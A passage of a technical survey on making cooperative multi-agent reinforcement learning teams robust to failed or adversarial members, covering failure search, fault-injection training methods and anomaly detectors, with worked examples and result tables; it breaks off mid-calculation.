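The filter did not help in every setting. It made no significant difference to the failure rate in the game with a knight, a wizard and zombies, and it did not help in the coin-collecting game when each agent had its own network. In cooperative navigation with three agents sharing one network, it made failures harder to find. Only 3.4 per cent of the random positions that passed the filter led to failure, compared with 5.0 per cent of all random positions. The genetic search found failures in 5.9 per cent of its episodes with the filter, compared with 20.7 per cent without it.

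To find out why, Gross and colleagues tracked the gap through whole episodes of two games.

| Game | Networks | Failures with a gap at the start | Gap only later | No gap at any step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, wizard and zombies | Shared | 10.7% | 3.8% | 85.4% |
| Knight, wizard and zombies | Separate | 6.0% | 31.2% | 62.8% |
| Navigation, 2 agents | Shared | 16.3% | 9.9% | 73.8% |
| Navigation, 2 agents | Separate | 22.3% | 59.5% | 18.2% |

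The threshold produces a gap at the start of about 10 per cent of all episodes, so the figures for the zombie game are no better than chance. Most failures in that game never produce a gap, perhaps because the agents agree on a wrong estimate. Agents that share a network may be especially prone to this.

In navigation with separate networks, most failures produce a gap, but usually after the episode has started. Checking for gaps throughout the episode would catch 82 per cent of failures. It would also raise an alarm in 38 per cent of successful episodes, and because failures are rare, only about one alarm in eight would precede a failure.

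In the coin-collecting game with a shared network, the genetic search alone had raised both the average reward and the failure rate, and adding the filter raised both further. Together, the search and filter raised the average reward from 21.4 for random positions to 27.6, and the failure rate from 8.6 to 25.0 per cent. Gross and colleagues attribute this to the genetic search, which had only noisy information about how good each starting position was. That can't be the whole explanation, because filtering random positions also raised the average reward (to 23.6) and the failure rate (to 13.2 per cent). The gap itself seems to pick out unusually good episodes as well as unusually bad ones.

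### Separating mistakes from hard situations

A low return doesn't prove that the team made a mistake, because the situation may have been hopeless. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, deal with this by comparing the team with others in the same situation. They tested TiZero, a team of ten learned players that had mastered a football simulator in 45 days of training. For each starting position they estimated the regret:

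regret = result of a reference team against TiZero − result of TiZero against itself

The result is 1 for scoring, −1 for conceding and 0 if nobody scores. If a reference team scores from a position in which TiZero concedes, the regret is 1 − (−1) = 2, which shows that TiZero could have done better. The reference teams were 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple programs supplied with the simulator. A reference team only had to do better than TiZero from that position, not overall.

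The search divides the pitch into 160 areas and sorts positions by which area the ball is in. For each area and reference team, it keeps the position with the highest regret found so far, then shifts the players and the ball slightly to look for one with higher regret. This gives the developer a map of different weaknesses instead of many versions of the same one. The search found that TiZero plays poorly near the opponent's goal, mishandles the offside rule and sometimes scores own goals.

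Each regret estimate averages only four repetitions, so it is noisy. Any search that keeps the highest of many noisy estimates will keep some that were high by luck. The developer should rerun the worst positions before trying to repair anything.

### What each search needs and what it can prove

Which method a developer can use depends mostly on what information is available.

| Method | What it looks for | What it needs |
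|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Liu | Critical agents and their worst actions at each step | The full state, a value network learned from the team's play, a simulator, and access to the agents' networks to alter observations |
| Chen and colleagues | Agents whose random actions would change the return most | The agents' observations and actions, and a simulator to train in |
| Li and colleagues | The most damaging group of k agents | Recorded episodes with rewards, and a simulator to confirm the damage |
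| Gross and colleagues | Starting positions that lead to failure | Each agent's own action values, and a simulator |
| Samvelyan and colleagues | Starting positions in which another team would do better | A simulator with adjustable starting positions, and other trained or programmed teams |

The gap filter doesn't work with standard MAPPO, which trains one critic for all the agents and so has no separate value estimates to compare. The filter also needs well-trained value estimates. With partly trained shared networks, applying it to random positions often selected fewer failures than chance would.

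Anyone can confirm a weakness by replaying the failure a search found, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the team has no weakness, because the search may have been a poor one. In Zhou and Liu's tests, an existing method that disturbed a single agent of the VDN team on 3s5z lowered the team's win rate only from 84 to 77 per cent, while Zhou and Liu's own search lowered it to 6 per cent. A developer who had used only the existing method might have approved the team. Even the method of Li and colleagues missed a more damaging group in one of its 18 tasks, in which 16 of 100 taxis failed. Zhou and Liu's method did more damage there than either version of Li and colleagues' method, and the learned selector did less damage than a random choice.

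The developer also cannot learn from a search how often the team will fail in use. The 22.7 per cent failure rate in Speaker Listener applies to starting positions that the search picked because they looked bad. The developer can estimate the real rate only from random test runs.

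## Training the team to work with a failed member

Once a developer knows which failures do the most damage, the team can train with those failures. In Zhao and colleagues' method, a coach makes agents crash more often as the team improves. Other methods train an adversary, teach the agents to guess which teammates have failed, or simulate no failures at all. Each method prepares a team for some faults better than for others.

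### The max-min objective

Most of these methods pursue some version of the same goal. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*, write it as a sum of two parts:

max over π of { J(π) + E over K of [ min over π̂ of J(π̂, π) ] }

J(π) is the return of the healthy team. K is the group of agents that fails, drawn from a distribution that reflects which failures the developer expects, and π̂ is the policy of the failed agents. The inner minimum finds the behaviour that hurts the team most, and the outer maximum finds the team policy that does best in spite of it. The agents have to settle on π without knowing who will fail. (A robust Markov game has the same max-min form, but there the worst case lies in the environment.)

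In the lifting game, this objective can train robot 1 to avoid lifting even when robot 2 rarely fails. Suppose only robot 2 can fail, and the worst it can do is nothing. If robot 1 can't tell when this happens, always lifting scores 10 + (−5) = 5 and always doing the small job scores 3 + 3 = 6, so training favours the small job. Giving both parts equal weight assumes that robot 2 fails in half of all episodes. If it fails in only one episode out of ten, lifting averages 8.5 points, 5.5 more than the small job. A developer can avoid this loss by giving the second part less weight. Letting robot 1 see the failure is better still, because it raises the score under the original objective to 10 + 3 = 13.

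The objective also requires a lot of computation. Ten agents can fail in 1,023 combinations, each with its own worst-case behaviour, so no practical method can cover them all thoroughly.

### Losing members at random

The shortcut that takes the least computation is to vary the team at random instead of searching for the worst case. de Souza Lamenza and colleagues trained their data-collecting drones in teams of one to eight, so when a drone fails in flight, the survivors form a team of a size they have already practised with. The training program marks missing drones so that the networks ignore them, and it stops counting a failed drone's future rewards after its last action. This avoids the error in QMIX of estimating future rewards as if a dead robot could still take good actions.

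A team of eight produces eight times as much experience per step as a single drone, so small teams could get too little practice. The program therefore draws team size N with probability proportional to 1/N. About 37 per cent of episodes start with one drone and about 5 per cent with eight. Compared with drawing all sizes equally often, this raised the success rate by 3 percentage points on average and by 9.7 points for a single drone, which has to finish the job if all the others fail.

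de Souza Lamenza and colleagues then tested whether the drones also need to practise with failures during a mission. The table gives success rates in per cent. The failure probabilities apply to each drone at each step.

| Failure probability in training | Test without failures | Test with 0.05% | Test with 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.60 | 99.60 | 99.66 |
| 0.05% | 99.09 | 99.09 | 98.92 |
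| 0.2% | 99.60 | 99.60 | 99.60 |

Adding failures to the training brought no consistent gain. Each row comes from only one training run, so the slightly lower figures in the middle row may be due to chance. A simpler network that filled the places of missing drones with a fixed number also succeeded in nearly all missions after training on varying team sizes. With a single drone, it did 6.5 points better than the special network. Varying the team size therefore probably matters more than using the special network.

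This training prepares the other drones for one that lands or disappears, but it gives them no practice with one that stays in the air and flies the wrong way. A developer can provide that practice by making agents take random wrong actions during training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) did this with QMIX on six StarCraft maps in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Against new random disturbances, these teams won 89.4 per cent of their battles on average, compared with 78.6 per cent for ordinary QMIX teams. They won 99.3 per cent without disturbance, so the practice did not measurably harm their normal performance.

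### Small errors everywhere, or one large failure

Random faults rarely make an agent take the worst action at the worst moment. An adversary trained to lower the team's return can find such cases, but training it must be computationally feasible.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, introduced M3DDPG, a max-min version of MADDPG. While agent i learns, it assumes that all the other agents act slightly worse for it than they intend to. When actions are continuous, finding the worst joint action takes too much computation. M3DDPG therefore moves each of the other agents' actions a small step in the direction in which agent i's critic falls fastest:

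âⱼ = aⱼ − α × ∂Qᵢ/∂aⱼ

where α sets the size of the step. In four games that mix cooperation and competition, agents trained this way clearly outperformed agents trained with existing methods.

Training with small changes to every agent's actions does not prepare a team for one agent's complete failure. Suppose robot 2 normally lifts a table with a force of 1, and training varies this between 0.9 and 1.1. Robot 1 learns to keep the table level when its partner lifts a little too weakly. If robot 2's motor fails, the force drops to 0, and robot 1 should put the table down. Training never rewarded that response, because carrying on is still the best choice at a force of 0.9. The slope of the critic at a force of 1 also gives little information about what happens at 0.

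A small disturbance leaves out the breakdown of a single robot, but a larger one causes a different problem. If four teammates may all drop to a force of 0, the worst case is that all four fail together. The fifth robot then learns that cooperation is pointless, because the team is preparing for a disaster that hardly ever happens.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, found that a single adversary easily misled both MADDPG and M3DDPG teams in StarCraft. In one replay, the adversary walked away from the battle and drew two teammates after it, leaving the last one to face three opponents. M3DDPG did much better than MADDPG in a later test with ten real robots, although the adversary still misled some of them. Real robots all have small errors in position and movement, the kind of disturbance M3DDPG trains for.

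In *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*, Phan, Belzner and colleagues (2021) make whole agents fail instead. In their method, RADAR, each agent has one policy that helps the team and another that harms it. Every ten episodes, the program draws a new share of harmful agents at random between 0 and 1, and in each episode it randomly chooses which agents are harmful. The helpful and harmful policies learn in turn, so each side trains against a fixed opponent. RADAR uses VDN, which sums the agents' values, because a sum works for any number of agents.

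Phan and colleagues tested RADAR in two grid games, one in which four or eight predators catch prey and one in which four or sixteen agents visit factory machines to complete lists of tasks. The test antagonists came from separate training runs and made up a quarter, half or three quarters of the team. In other tests, unfamiliar but helpful agents replaced half the team. Judged by its worst result across these tests, RADAR was clearly the best method in three of the four settings, and several ordinary methods matched it in the smaller predator game. M3DDPG came last in all four. Phan and colleagues explain that an agent that treats all its teammates as opponents earns too little reward to learn from if the task is too hard to do alone.

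The study also tested training with a fixed share of harmful agents. Making half the team harmful worked well with sixteen factory agents. With four agents, it did worse on average than training with no harmful agents. When all agents but one were harmful, the remaining agent improved quickly at first and then got worse, because the others learned to block it. If the share is drawn at random, the developer doesn't need to find the right value for each task.

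RADAR was slightly worse than the ordinary methods at working with unfamiliar helpful agents, except in the large factory, where it did best. The published rule rounds the number of harmful agents up, so the team almost never trains with only helpful agents, which may partly explain the gap.

### From one adversary to a pack

A team that trains against a single adversary may learn to handle only that adversary's behavior. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced training against an adversary for single agents, with a method called RARL. Its successor, RAP, trains several adversaries and picks one at random each time.

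*Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents ROMANCE, a method that evolves a population of attackers. Attackers survive if they lower the team's return and behave differently from one another, and the team trains against a changing selection of them. Each attacker can change only a limited number of actions per episode and disturbs one agent at a time.

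Lee and colleagues argue that teams trained this way learn to rely on the healthy agents to help the disturbed one. Their Wolfpack attack disturbs the helpers too. It first forces one randomly chosen agent to take a harmful action. For the next three steps, it disturbs the teammates whose own action values would change most in response. It uses a learned model of the game to predict when an attack would do the most damage. Accidents can follow the same pattern. If one drone fails and its neighbours cover its area, their batteries run down sooner and they may fail next.

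WALL is a method that trains a team against the Wolfpack attack. Lee and colleagues compared it with six other ways of training QMIX, using five training runs per method and map. One of the six was ERNIE, which *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a penalty that keeps an agent's policy from changing sharply when its observation changes slightly. The table gives win rates in per cent, averaged over the six maps.

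| How the team trained | Undisturbed | Random wrong actions | Evolved attackers | Wolfpack attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random wrong actions | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| ERNIE | 99.1 | 82.7 | 76.0 | 50.5 |
| One adversary (RARL) | 92.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
| Several adversaries (RAP) | 94.7 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| Evolved population (ROMANCE) | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
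| Wolfpack attack (WALL) | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

Training against several adversaries prepared the teams better than training against one, and an evolved population worked better still, especially against other evolved attackers. But when the helpers came under attack, the ROMANCE teams won only 59.1 per cent of their battles, while teams trained with only random wrong actions won 63.5 per cent. Training with random faults is therefore a strong baseline, and any method that needs more computation should have to outperform it.

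WALL had the highest average win rate in every test, including those that other methods had trained for. The gap was largest on the map with eight marines on each side, where ordinary QMIX won 11.4 per cent of its battles under the Wolfpack attack, ROMANCE won 28.6 per cent and WALL won 83.6 per cent. Lee and colleagues chose the attack's settings with these maps in mind, which may favour WALL. Each attack also lasts only four steps, so the results are weak evidence of how a team would cope with losing a member for good.

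Harsher training was not always better. With eight marines, disturbing three helpers produced the most robust team, while disturbing four made it hard for the team to learn at all. Choosing the first victim at random generally worked better than always choosing the agent whose failure looked most harmful, because the team practised in a wider range of situations.

### Working out who has failed

An agent trained with any of these methods can adapt to a failed teammate if its history contains enough clues, but the training doesn't explicitly teach it to look for them. Li and colleagues make this an explicit task by using a Bayesian game, in which players don't know one another's type. At the start of each episode, each agent is randomly made either healthy or Byzantine, meaning that an adversary controls it. The types stay the same until the episode ends.

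If θ records who has failed, a policy without beliefs maximises

E over θ from p(θ) of [ min over π̂ of V(s, θ) ]

where p(θ) is how likely each failure is before the episode begins. In the Bayesian game, agent i replaces p(θ) with its belief p(θ | hᵢ), which it updates from its history hᵢ as it observes the others.

The lifting game shows why this helps. Suppose robot 2 fails in one episode out of ten, and a healthy robot 2 misses one lift in a hundred. At the start, lifting is worth about 8.4 points on average, so robot 1 should try it. If robot 2 then misses a lift, the probability that it has failed jumps to

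0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.92

and another attempt is worth about −3.8 points. Robot 1 should switch to the small job. A policy based only on the initial 10 per cent would keep lifting.

Each agent would need the others' policies to update its belief exactly, so in practice a neural network estimates which teammate has failed. During training, the network learns from the correct answer, which the simulator provides. The agent's policy takes the network's estimate as an extra input. The adversary learns faster than the team, so the team always trains against something close to the current worst case. Li and colleagues call the method EIR-MAPPO.

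As the number of steps goes to infinity, a policy with beliefs about which agent has failed provably does at least as well against the worst-case adversary as one without. The guarantee holds only in this limit because the belief needs time to settle on the right agent. If the first wrong action tips the table over, the belief becomes correct too late to help.

Li and colleagues tested EIR-MAPPO in the small two-state game of Han and colleagues, a foraging game, and a StarCraft battle of four marines against three. In the StarCraft battle, the team can lose one marine to hostile control and still match the enemy in number. Averaged over several kinds of disturbance, the method's reward was higher than that of the baselines by 5.81 per cent in the two-state game, 5.88 per cent in the foraging game and 25.45 per cent in StarCraft. Against worst-case adversaries, it did about as well as a version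 given the identity of the failed agent. When no agent had failed, it matched ordinary MAPPO.

In replays of a team trained without beliefs, two damaged marines retreated because the adversary was moving forward as if to cover them, and the enemy killed a weaker teammate they had left exposed. In the EIR-MAPPO team, a healthy marine moved forward to shield the damaged ones, and all of them fired at the same enemy. The EIR-MAPPO team had trained only against wrong actions, but it also coped well with false observations, probably because a false observation does harm by causing a wrong action.

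### Faults where they hurt most

An adversary that interferes all the time can leave the team with little chance to learn its task. Mguni and colleagues designed their method, MARTA, to create faults selectively. It adds two learners during training, the Switcher and the Adversary, and the developer removes them afterwards. At each step, the Switcher chooses one agent to malfunction, or none. If it chooses one, the Adversary controls that agent's action, and the other agents learn to respond. The Adversary can act at random to imitate an ordinary fault, or it can follow a worst-case policy.

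Each intervention costs the Switcher a fixed amount c. It tries to maximise

−E[ sum over t of γᵗ × (rₜ + c × [1 if it makes an agent fail at step t, otherwise 0]) ]

The Switcher benefits when the team does worse, but intervening is worthwhile only if it lowers the team's expected return by more than c. Suppose a fault lowers that return by half a point while the table is on the floor and by 75 points while the robots are holding it up. With c = 0.1, the Switcher would interfere in both situations. With c = 10, it would interfere only while the robots were holding the table up. With c = 100, it would never interfere, and the team would train as if MARTA were switched off.

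A small c therefore gives constant adversarial training, which risks making the team overcautious, while a large c limits practice to the worst moments. In a traffic game where vehicles must cross junctions without colliding, the Switcher interfered less as c rose. It concentrated on the junctions and on the points where vehicles enter or leave the map. Because c is measured in points of return, a good value for one task may be useless for another. A second version of MARTA replaces c with a fixed limit on the number of malfunctions, which may be easier to choose, and the Switcher learns how best to use those that remain.

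The timing of malfunctions during training seems to matter. In SimpleTag, an MPE game where several pursuers must catch an evader, training with the learned Switcher produced much better teams than training with a Switcher that triggered malfunctions at random.

Mguni and colleagues prove that the game between the team and the Switcher has a single max-min value in every state, and that a version of Q-learning with a separate table entry for each case converges to it with probability 1. They also extend the proof to estimates that are weighted sums of fixed features, where the error is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest error such a sum could achieve, or about seven times for γ = 0.99.

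The guarantee does not extend to deep neural networks, which all the experiments use. It also assumes that the Switcher intervenes a finite number of times, and the learning rule uses the full state, while real agents see only part of it. Even when learning converges, the team may perform badly, because the value it converges to will be low if the task can't be done without the failed agent.

The table shows part of the results. Each figure is the average return in tests with malfunctions, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

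| Task | Base algorithm | Without MARTA | With MARTA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 3 marines | VDN | 2.57 ± 3.14 | 5.57 ± 1.74 | 116.7% |
| StarCraft, 8 marines | VDN | 5.08 ± 0.38 | 5.58 ± 0.54 | 9.8% |
| Foraging | QMIX | 0.65 ± 0.28 | 0.94 ± 0.04 | 44.6% |
| Foraging | VDN | 0.94 ± 0.00 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 3.2% |
| SimpleTag | QMIX | 395 ± 15 | 480 ± 26 | 21.4% |
| Traffic | QMIX | −54.2 ± 1.1 | −48.2 ± 4.7 | 11.1% |

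The largest gain, 116.7 per cent, is also the least certain, because the scores of the three VDN runs without MARTA varied so much that their standard deviation is larger than their average. If the scores use the usual StarCraft scale with a maximum of 20, then even with MARTA, the team was far from winning regularly.

The foraging gain of 44.6 per cent depends on the comparison with QMIX. A plain VDN team scored as much as QMIX with MARTA, even though the VDN team faced a malfunction probability of 40 per cent per step instead of 20, so a developer could have got the same improvement by switching from QMIX to VDN. The SimpleTag result is more convincing, because the runs varied less and the gain with VDN (21.2 per cent) was almost the same as with QMIX. In the traffic game, QMIX with MARTA learned more slowly than plain QMIX at first but later overtook it.

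Mguni and colleagues also compared MARTA with EIR-MAPPO. The two did about equally well when the same agent was at risk in training and testing, but MARTA did better in all four environments when any agent could malfunction at any step of the test. This is plausible, because a belief about which agent has failed is of little use if the fault has moved to another agent by the next step.

### Training without simulated faults

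The last method, MIR3, trains the team without making any agent fail. Li and colleagues argue that careful drivers keep a safe distance from everybody rather than rehearsing every possible accident. MIR3 encourages similar general caution by limiting how strongly an agent's actions depend on what it has observed.

The measure of this dependence is mutual information:

I(h; a) = H(a) − H(a | h)

H(a) is the uncertainty about an agent's action, and H(a | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know its history. Suppose robot 1 lifts on half of all steps. If it lifts exactly when it sees robot 2 getting ready, its history settles the action completely and the mutual information is 1 bit. If it follows robot 2's lead nine times out of ten, the figure is about 0.53 bits, and if it ignores robot 2 it is zero. MIR3 subtracts a penalty from the team reward at every step:

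r − λ × I(h; a)

Under the penalty, agents react to their observations only where doing so earns enough extra reward to outweigh it. A failed agent affects its teammates' later decisions by changing what they observe, so its errors have less influence when teammates react less strongly. The penalty should reduce overreactions like that of Liu and colleagues' agent, which stopped between two empty landmarks.

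Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, maximising the reduced reward also maximises a lower bound on the max-min objective. One condition is that training covers all possible histories equally, which they admit may not hold in practice, so the evidence for MIR3 is mainly experimental.

On six StarCraft tasks, MIR3 coped better with a worst-case adversary than M3DDPG, ERNIE and other methods that train with disturbances. It also did better against two adversaries, with simulated quadrotors, and under ordinary problems such as noisy observations and agents that sometimes repeat their previous action. With the quadrotors, it outperformed EIR-MAPPO as well. Li and colleagues suggest that belief-based training can't cover each possible failure well enough as the number of agents grows.

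Ten small wheeled robots then ran the policies trained in simulation. They had to gather in one place in an arena two metres square, while one of them followed a worst-case policy. Over ten runs per method, MIR3's average reward was 14.29 per cent higher than that of the best alternative. Ten runs are not many, but evidence from physical robots is rare, and these robots had real errors of position and movement on top of the simulated fault.

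MIR3 also trains quickly. It took 3 per cent longer than plain MADDPG on the gathering task and 11 per cent longer with four marines, though 55 per cent longer with nine. Methods that simulate faults took 149 per cent longer than MIR3 on the gathering task.

The weight λ has to be set carefully. On the map where Li and colleagues varied it, the best value was 0.0005. At higher values, the agents could no longer use their observations properly, and performance collapsed with and without an adversary. A milder form of this problem may appear in tasks like the lifting game, where robot 1 does best by watching its partner and changing its plan, because MIR3 penalises this useful reaction along with the harmful ones. MIR3 may therefore be a poor choice for tasks where healthy agents have to switch plans, though it suits those where they can carry on much as before.

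### The price of caution

The main objection to this training is that a team taught to expect failure becomes timid and does worse when every member works. The lifting game shows how this can happen, and the StarCraft results partly support the objection. Without disturbance, teams trained against a single adversary won 92.5 per cent of their battles, compared with 98.7 per cent for ordinary QMIX teams. The drop was smaller for teams trained against several adversaries (94.7 per cent) or an evolved population (97.0 per cent).

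However, the loss may come from failed training runs rather than from caution. On the map with the largest loss, the RARL teams won 84.0 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 33.7 over five training runs. Four runs near 99 per cent and one near 24 would give these figures. Overly cautious teams would probably win slightly less often in every run, so training more likely broke down in one or two runs. A developer can guard against this by training several teams and discarding the failures.

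Teams can also be trained for failures without performing worse when nothing fails. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* reports that agents trained with an adversary did better than ordinary ones even when the adversary was absent, although those were single agents controlling simulated bodies. The WALL teams and the teams trained with random wrong actions won slightly more undisturbed battles than ordinary QMIX. EIR-MAPPO and MIR3 performed about as well as the algorithms they build on. Beliefs about teammates help because an agent can cooperate fully until it has a reason to doubt them.

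These replies are weak because the StarCraft maps are easy for a healthy team. Ordinary QMIX wins almost every battle on them, so a team can probably play more cautiously and still win. Robust training might clearly hurt performance on a task with a narrow margin, such as a delivery that drones can only just complete on one battery. MARTA's returns don't show whether training with selective faults avoids this loss, since they all come from tests with malfunctions. A developer should therefore measure performance without malfunctions on the real task before and after robust training, and stop adding faults when the loss outweighs the expected benefit.

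### Choosing a method

The papers tested the methods on different tasks and faults, so the table lists each method with the fault it is designed for and does not rank them. Training with random faults is a sensible starting point in most cases because it takes few resources and provides a baseline for comparing the other methods.

| Expected fault | Method to try | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A member drops out and the others can see it | Varying team sizes | No practice with a member that misleads the others |
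| Occasional wrong actions by any agent | Random wrong actions in training | Rarely produces the worst case |
| Small errors in every agent's actions | M3DDPG | Poor preparation for one large failure |
| An unknown number of members fail or change their behaviour | RADAR | Slightly worse cooperation in some tasks |
| Brief faults of many kinds, one agent at a time | ROMANCE | Weak when the helpers fail too |
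| One failure that spreads to the agents coming to help | WALL | Tested only with short disturbances |
| One unknown agent misbehaves for the whole episode | EIR-MAPPO | Needs time to identify the agent, and struggles with large teams or moving faults |
| Faults that can strike any agent and matter most at certain moments | MARTA | The cost c or the budget needs tuning |
| Unknown faults, where the others can carry on much as before | MIR3 | Discourages useful reactions as well as harmful ones |

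## Detecting and handling a failed member

Even a team trained to handle failures may still need to detect them. Detection is easy if a failed drone disappears from the others' observations, as in de Souza Lamenza and colleagues' tests, but harder if the drone keeps flying and reporting while doing the wrong thing. A failed member can also harm the team earlier, while the agents are still learning from one another.

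### Predicting what a teammate will do

Robot 1 can notice that something is wrong with robot 2 without knowing the cause, as long as it knows how robot 2 normally behaves. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a detector on this idea. They first trained a team and froze its policies. Then they let the team play another 20,000 episodes, in which networks learned to predict a teammate's next action from another agent's own observations. At each step the detector scores the action that the teammate really took:

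score = log( predicted probability of the action taken / highest predicted probability )

Suppose the network predicts that robot 2 will lift with probability 0.6, step with probability 0.3 and let go with probability 0.1. The score is 0 if robot 2 lifts and log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8, if it lets go. When the network assigns all three actions equal probability, each scores 0, so robot 2's score doesn't drop when its action can't be predicted. The detector averages the scores and raises an alarm when the average falls below a threshold.

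Because the detector uses only actions, it can detect a broken sensor or a broken policy but can't distinguish between the two. The observer must also be able to see its teammate's actions or infer them from the teammate's movements.

Kazari and colleagues tested the detector in four simulated games. One agent either followed a worst-case policy or acted on observations altered by Lin and colleagues' method. The table gives the AUC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen faulty episode as more abnormal than a randomly chosen healthy one. A detector that guessed at random would have an AUC of 0.5.

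| Game | Worst-case policy | Altered observations |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 5 agents (2s3z) | 1 | 0.999 |
| StarCraft, 10 agents (MMM) | 1 | 0.999 |
| Chase with 3 pursuers (MPE) | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Foraging, 5 agents | 0.979 | 0.873 |

On the ten-agent map, where a battle can last 150 steps, the detector caught a fault in fewer than ten steps on average, with almost no false alarms. It took up to about 20 steps when the fault began at a random point in the first half of the battle. An average over the whole episode reacts slowly to a late fault. If healthy steps score −0.2 on average, faulty ones score −2 and the threshold is −0.5, a fault that begins after 100 healthy steps goes unnoticed for 20 steps. An average over the last 20 steps would cross the same threshold in four. But short averages fluctuate more, so the developer has to set a lower threshold to avoid false alarms. Kazari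 and colleagues found that averaging over very few steps made detection slower when false alarms were held at 1 per cent of episodes.

### Motors and other continuous actions

A drone's motor can run at any speed, so its actions don't form a short list with a probability for each. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore had the network predict an average action and the normal spread around it. The score becomes

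z = −½ D²

where D is the distance between the actual and the predicted action, measured in units of the normal spread. If the network expects a speed of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the drone flies at 2.3, then D is 3 and z is −4.5.

Kazari and colleagues prove that if the prediction is accurate, z has an average of −d/2 and a variance of d/2 in every situation, where d is the number of quantities in the action. The detector can therefore add up departures from a known average:

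cₜ = max(0, cₜ₋₁ + (m − zₜ)/σ − w)

Here m is the normal average, σ is the standard deviation and w is a small allowance for ordinary variation. With two quantities, m is −1 and σ is 1. If w is 0.5, a typical healthy step lowers the sum by 0.5, but never below zero. A step that scores −3 raises it by 1.5, so with the alarm set at 5, four such steps in a row are enough. A long healthy record doesn't hide a new fault, as it does with an average over the whole episode. (A second sum catches actions that fit the prediction too well.)

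The table shows average team rewards and AUC scores in four games, again with one failed agent.

| Game | Reward without fault | Reward, random actions | AUC, random actions | Reward, worst-case policy | AUC, worst-case policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | −12.7 | −75.6 | 0.995 | −107.6 | 0.996 |
| Tag | 101.8 | 68.1 | 0.843 | 64.9 | 0.993 |
| World Comm | 37.6 | 30.4 | 0.677 | 26.7 | 0.995 |
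| Pistonball | 228.6 | 202.1 | 0.997 | 83.1 | 0.999 |

Kazari and colleagues conclude that only faults with very little effect on the team can escape the detector. Their results for random actions don't fully support this. In World Comm, random actions did two thirds as much damage as the worst-case policy, but the detector did little better than guessing. In Tag, they did about nine tenths as much damage, and the detector's AUC was only 0.843. Random actions resemble an ordinary breakdown more than a worst-case policy does, so a developer can't assume that a harmful breakdown will be easy to detect.

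In the 2023 study, Kazari and colleagues had already trained an adversary in the foraging game to avoid detection. It did as much damage as the worst-case policy, but the detector caught it in only about a fifth of episodes. They suggest this may be because the agents see too little of what their teammates see, or because the task needs such exact cooperation that a small deviation ruins it.

### How often a healthy team raises an alarm

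The AUC doesn't tell a developer how many alarms to expect in normal use. Suppose each of five healthy agents triggers a false alarm once in 10,000 steps on average, and a mission lasts 1,000 steps. The mission then has 5,000 chances for a false alarm, and the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

About 39 per cent of missions would have a false alarm. Reducing this to 1 per cent would require a rate of about one false alarm in 500,000 agent-steps. These figures treat false alarms as independent. If they come in bursts, the same average rate affects fewer missions.

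If every agent watches the four others, there are 20 detectors instead of five. With the same error rate per detector, 86 per cent of missions would have a false alarm. Kazari and colleagues suggest that a team could wait until several observers agree. If the observers' errors were independent, requiring two to suspect the same agent at the same step would cut that share to about 0.03 per cent. In practice, two observers will often misread the same unusual but harmless manoeuvre, so the improvement will be smaller.

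Published false-alarm rates also need careful reading. The tests of the 2023 detector appear to count only alarms about one chosen agent. If each agent on the ten-agent map had a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per battle, almost 10 per cent of battles would have at least one false alarm.

False alarms matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a member fails in one mission out of 100 and every failure triggers an alarm. At the 39 per cent false-alarm rate, only about one in 40 missions with an alarm would contain a real failure.

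### Responding to an alarm

Kazari and colleagues mention two possible responses, removing the suspected agent and having the others adjust their policies, but they tested only detection. The best response depends on what the team can still do and how likely the alarm is to be correct.

Ignoring a suspected agent's messages is often the least disruptive option. For this to work, its teammates' policies must still function when a message is missing, which they can learn by training with unreliable communication. Ignoring signals might have helped Bjerknes and Winfield's physical robots, which sometimes failed to break free of stranded members that were still signalling.

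Ignoring a healthy teammate wastes the information it has. In the cooperative communication game, a listener that ignored a healthy speaker and picked a landmark at random would succeed only a third of the time, compared with 84 per cent when it listened. Even when a drone is faulty and its teammates ignore its messages, they still have to keep clear of it in the air.

A teammate can instead take over the suspect's role. It needs the right equipment, enough time or battery, and practice in the other job. The agents also have to agree on who will step in, which is difficult if each has its own detector and only some have raised an alarm. After a false alarm, two drones may photograph the same part of the bridge while no drone covers the part that one of them left.

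If nobody can take over, the team can switch to a plan that doesn't need the suspect. In the lifting game, robot 1 should give up the joint lift only if the probability that its partner has failed is above 7/15, or about 47 per cent. The threshold comes from the cost of each mistake. Giving up on a healthy partner costs 7 points (10 − 3), and lifting with a failed one costs 8 compared with doing the small job (3 + 5). In general, switching pays when

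probability of failure > C / (C + L)

where C is the cost of switching unnecessarily and L is the cost of carrying on with a failed partner.

An alarm alone may not raise the probability that far. Suppose robot 2 fails in one mission out of ten and the detector catches 95 per cent of failures. If 39 per cent of healthy missions also produce an alarm, the probability of failure after an alarm is

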